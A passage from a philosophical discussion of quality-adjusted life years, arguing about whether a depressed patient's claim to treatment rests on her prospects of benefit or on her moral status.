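and the gap between the patients shrinks from 4 to 0.8. Someone who treats her present state as permanent will underestimate what she stands to gain by surviving.

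When the treatment is for the depression itself, the same method may even give her priority. Raising her quality of life from 0.5 to 0.9 for ten years is worth 4 quality-adjusted years, and a treatment with a 30% chance of doing this is still worth 1.2 on average. Raising a healthier person from 0.9 to 0.95 for the same period is worth 0.5. Christiano's comparison with natural talent leads to a similar conclusion, since it makes a reduced capacity a reason for more help.

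A patient who has tried every available treatment without success can't rely on this argument, because she may have little to gain from trying again. If her claim to equal concern depended on her prospects, it would weaken each time a treatment failed. It is more secure if it depends on her status, which she keeps as long as she can feel at all, and perhaps as long as she is conscious.
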